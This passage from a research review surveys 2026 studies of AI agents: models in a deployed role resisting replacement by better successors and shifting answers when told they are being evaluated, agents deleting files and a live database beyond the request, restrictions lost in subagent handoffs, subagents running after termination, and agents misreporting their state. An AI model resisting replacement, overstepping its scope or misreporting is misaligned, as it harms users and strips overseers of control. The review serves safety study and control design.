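Reversals were most common when the new system was less than 2 points better. In those cases, a model in the deployed role would cite switching costs that the scenario didn't mention, then dismiss them when it was in the successor role. The experimenters also asked models to compare the two systems as outsiders. The outsiders' verdicts mostly agreed with the successor's, so the inconsistency came mainly from the deployed role.

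Reasoning at length before answering reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% when it answered directly and 41.6% when it reasoned first. The experimenters also added sentences to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Added to the instructions | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% |
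| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

A fine-tuned version is one that developers have trained further. The reasoning model's rate with nothing added varied by about 15 points between runs, so the smaller differences in its column may be noise. Its rate was lower when it was told about an evaluation, which suggests that it adjusts its answers when it knows it is being tested.

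The result for the fine-tuned successor fits Salib's argument that an AI would be wary of a successor with different goals, since an adjusted copy is more likely to share its predecessor's goals. But the scenarios included no information about either system's goals, and a model told that it is the deployed system may be acting out that role. A low rate can also be misleading. In a further test with real products, Claude-4.5-Sonnet accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted Gemini-3-Pro 89% of the time and Claude-4.5-Sonnet only 27%.

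The main test doesn't involve a limit that the successor might lack. A variant came closer to a safety question by describing the deployed model as a known security risk, more likely than its replacement to write malicious code. Six models took this version, and their rates ranged from 31% to 78%. The same method could test a scope limit by having the model choose between a successor that kept the limit and a slightly better one that didn't, once as the present system and once as an outsider.

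### Do agents stay within what the user asked?

Agents often exceed a user's request without changing themselves or delegating anything. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four coding products with six models on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one case, three of the four products deleted the file .env.old. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so an agent has to infer the boundary. This makes the behaviour hard to measure, because a test that states the boundary in the prompt only measures whether the agent can follow written limits.

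*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examined agents whose permissions on shared computer systems were broader than their assigned jobs. The agents went beyond their jobs only when the out-of-scope action was on their list of options. When it was listed, a competitive objective led them to take it, and they did so more often when a payoff was stated. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and for reasons unrelated to scope.

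This somewhat supports Matt's side of the dialogue, since the agents didn't look for forbidden options. The result may not hold for a six-month project, where an agent has to list its own options.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures by type. Actions outside the intended scope accounted for 498 reports, or 7.5%. Another 42, or 0.6%, concerned delegation that went beyond what the user had authorised, such as starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too many permissions. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. A subagent's actions may also be harder for users to notice than those of the agent they are talking to.

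OpenAI warned in its system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model can go beyond what the user intended and take destructive actions that the task doesn't call for (cited in Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *MasDrift*). Users later reported that agents had deleted personal files and a live database without authorisation.

### Does the restriction reach the subagent?

When a language model creates a subagent, the subagent may start with a copy of the whole conversation or with only a new prompt. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, found that copying everything harmed some smaller models, because they acted on conclusions that the parent had since abandoned. A fresh start avoids this, but the parent then has to repeat every restriction that matters. In the sample rules of *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, subagents inherit the parent's tools and permissions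 by default, but each prompt must be self-contained. A subagent could therefore have full access without seeing the instruction that limited its use. This is a version of Armstrong's subagent problem in which nobody is trying to get around the limit.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task required some preparation but left certain actions for the user to approve. For example, an agent might have to check pending supplier payments and draft a batch without issuing any, even though it had the tool to issue them. No task included a malicious instruction, so the only pressure to overstep came from the agent's tendency to finish a job.

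Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with six model configurations and several ways of organising the agents. In the supervisor trees, supervisors divided up the work and agents at the bottom used the tools. In the peer networks, agents passed work among themselves without a supervisor. A single agent with the same tools took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
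|---|---|---|
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisor trees | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Agents took reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three. The deeper trees also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the increase. The peer networks may have taken fewer reserved actions partly because they left work unfinished.

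Xu and colleagues conclude that coordination rather than weak models causes the failure, and a further experiment partly supports this. A team of weaker models led by a strong one took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, so the strong model's own record was a poor predictor of the team's. But a team made up entirely of the strong model did so in only 0.6% of tasks, which suggests that the quality of the subagents also matters.

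A restriction can fail even when it is passed on to the subagent, if the handoff weakens it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a summary that needs security approval before it leaves the company. A reviewing model correctly notes that the approval is missing, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next model sends the summary.

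The main experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction, and the researchers then varied the handoff. The table also includes two rows, of 48 episodes each, from a smaller comparison of ways to shorten a handoff.

| Type of handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| States the restriction directly | 0% | 0% |
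| Light summary (smaller comparison) | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff (smaller comparison) | 100% | 54.2% |
| Defers the matter to whoever is responsible | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Light summaries weakened a quarter of the restrictions but led to no forbidden actions, so a test that checked only the final action would have missed the weakening.

Restoring the restriction sharply reduced forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, with two models, which chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Adding four facts (that the action must stop, what condition is missing, who can resolve it and what to do meanwhile) reduced this to zero. When only the first fact was left out, the rate was 7.0%. In another experiment, adding only a label saying that the action must stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while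 adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. Asking the acting model to check its authorisation, without changing the handoffs, cut forbidden actions to 1.6%.

The acting models saw only the handoff and followed a policy of treating it as authoritative. Several handoff types were chosen because they might weaken a restriction. The percentages therefore show how badly delegation can go under these conditions, but they don't measure how often it goes badly in practice.

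Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth", where auth is a folder, becomes "clean up irrelevant files" as models summarise the work. Information can also be lost when subagents report back. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a website because the site barred automated visitors. It didn't report the block, so the model in charge kept sending the same request.

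Scope limits are mostly prohibitions, and prohibitions may be especially easy for agents to lose. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared rules that require an action with rules that forbid one, over long conversations with a single agent. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 followed the prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 20% at the twenty-fifth, but kept following the requirements throughout. One possible reason is that a required phrase appears in every reply, which reinforces the rule, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no trace in the conversation.

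Models also respond differently to harmful requests when they delegate, including in whether they refuse. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 hazardous tasks to six models. Each model worked first alone and then as a pair, with one copy instructing another.

| Model | Carried out in full alone | Carried out in full by the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
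| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The instructing models also worked under added pressure, such as a deadline, so delegation may not account for the whole increase. Claude's rate fell because the instructing copy refused most of the tasks. The study bears on scope limits less directly than *MasDrift* does, because it measures whether a subagent still refuses what it was trained to refuse, not whether the instructing model passes on a user's restriction.

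### Permissions that can only narrow

Engineers have a rule that an agent delegating a task may give a subagent some or all of its own permissions, but never more. This rule doesn't rely on the models remembering anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also narrowing the permissions at every step to what the task needs.

Suppose the grower allows the greenhouse agent to read the sensor log and change the pump settings. The agent creates a subagent to study the watering and lets it read only the log. That subagent can pass on access to the log, or to one week of it, but it can't let anyone change the pump settings. No agent in the chain can open the neighbours' valves, because the grower never gave the first agent that permission.

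Models don't always choose narrow permissions for subagents without being trained to. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which a subagent had to examine two satellite images. The original model gave the subagent a whole folder and three tools for reading and searching. After training on how to assign permissions, the model gave it only the two images, one file of information about them and a single tool for reading, and the system still completed the task.

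The rule limits what a subagent can reach but doesn't change its goal. A subagent whose goal is the highest possible yield will use everything within its permissions. If it may write to suppliers, it can try to persuade one of them to divert the neighbours' water. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, controls outside the models removed the harm from out-of-scope actions, but agents could still misreport their own state without leaving their scope. Narrow permissions also don't make a subagent stop on time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents may keep running after someone terminates the agent that started them, unless the stop signal is passed down to them.

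Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a user's restrictions. The first passed a record of permissions down the chain of agents, and each agent could remove permissions but not add them. This blocked up to 54.5% of the tool uses that the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. One likely reason is that agents lower in the chain can't restore a permission that was removed by mistake higher up. The second method compared every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall.

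Some restrictions are hard to check at the bottom of a delegation chain. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, points out that a subagent may lack the information that a rule refers to. If the rule is to leave the shared main alone whenever the district's tank is below half, a subagent that can't see the tank can't apply it. The framework assigns the check to the lowest agent in the chain that can evaluate the rule.

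Li and colleagues propose turning each restriction into a signed record with a stated scope and expiry date, which software checks before every important action. They argue that no such action could then break a recorded rule, provided that every action goes through the check and the software judges its effects correctly. But if the greenhouse agent persuaded a contractor by e-mail to move the neighbours' pipe, the contractor's work would not go through any check. The software would check only the e-mail, and would have to infer from its wording what the contractor was going to do.
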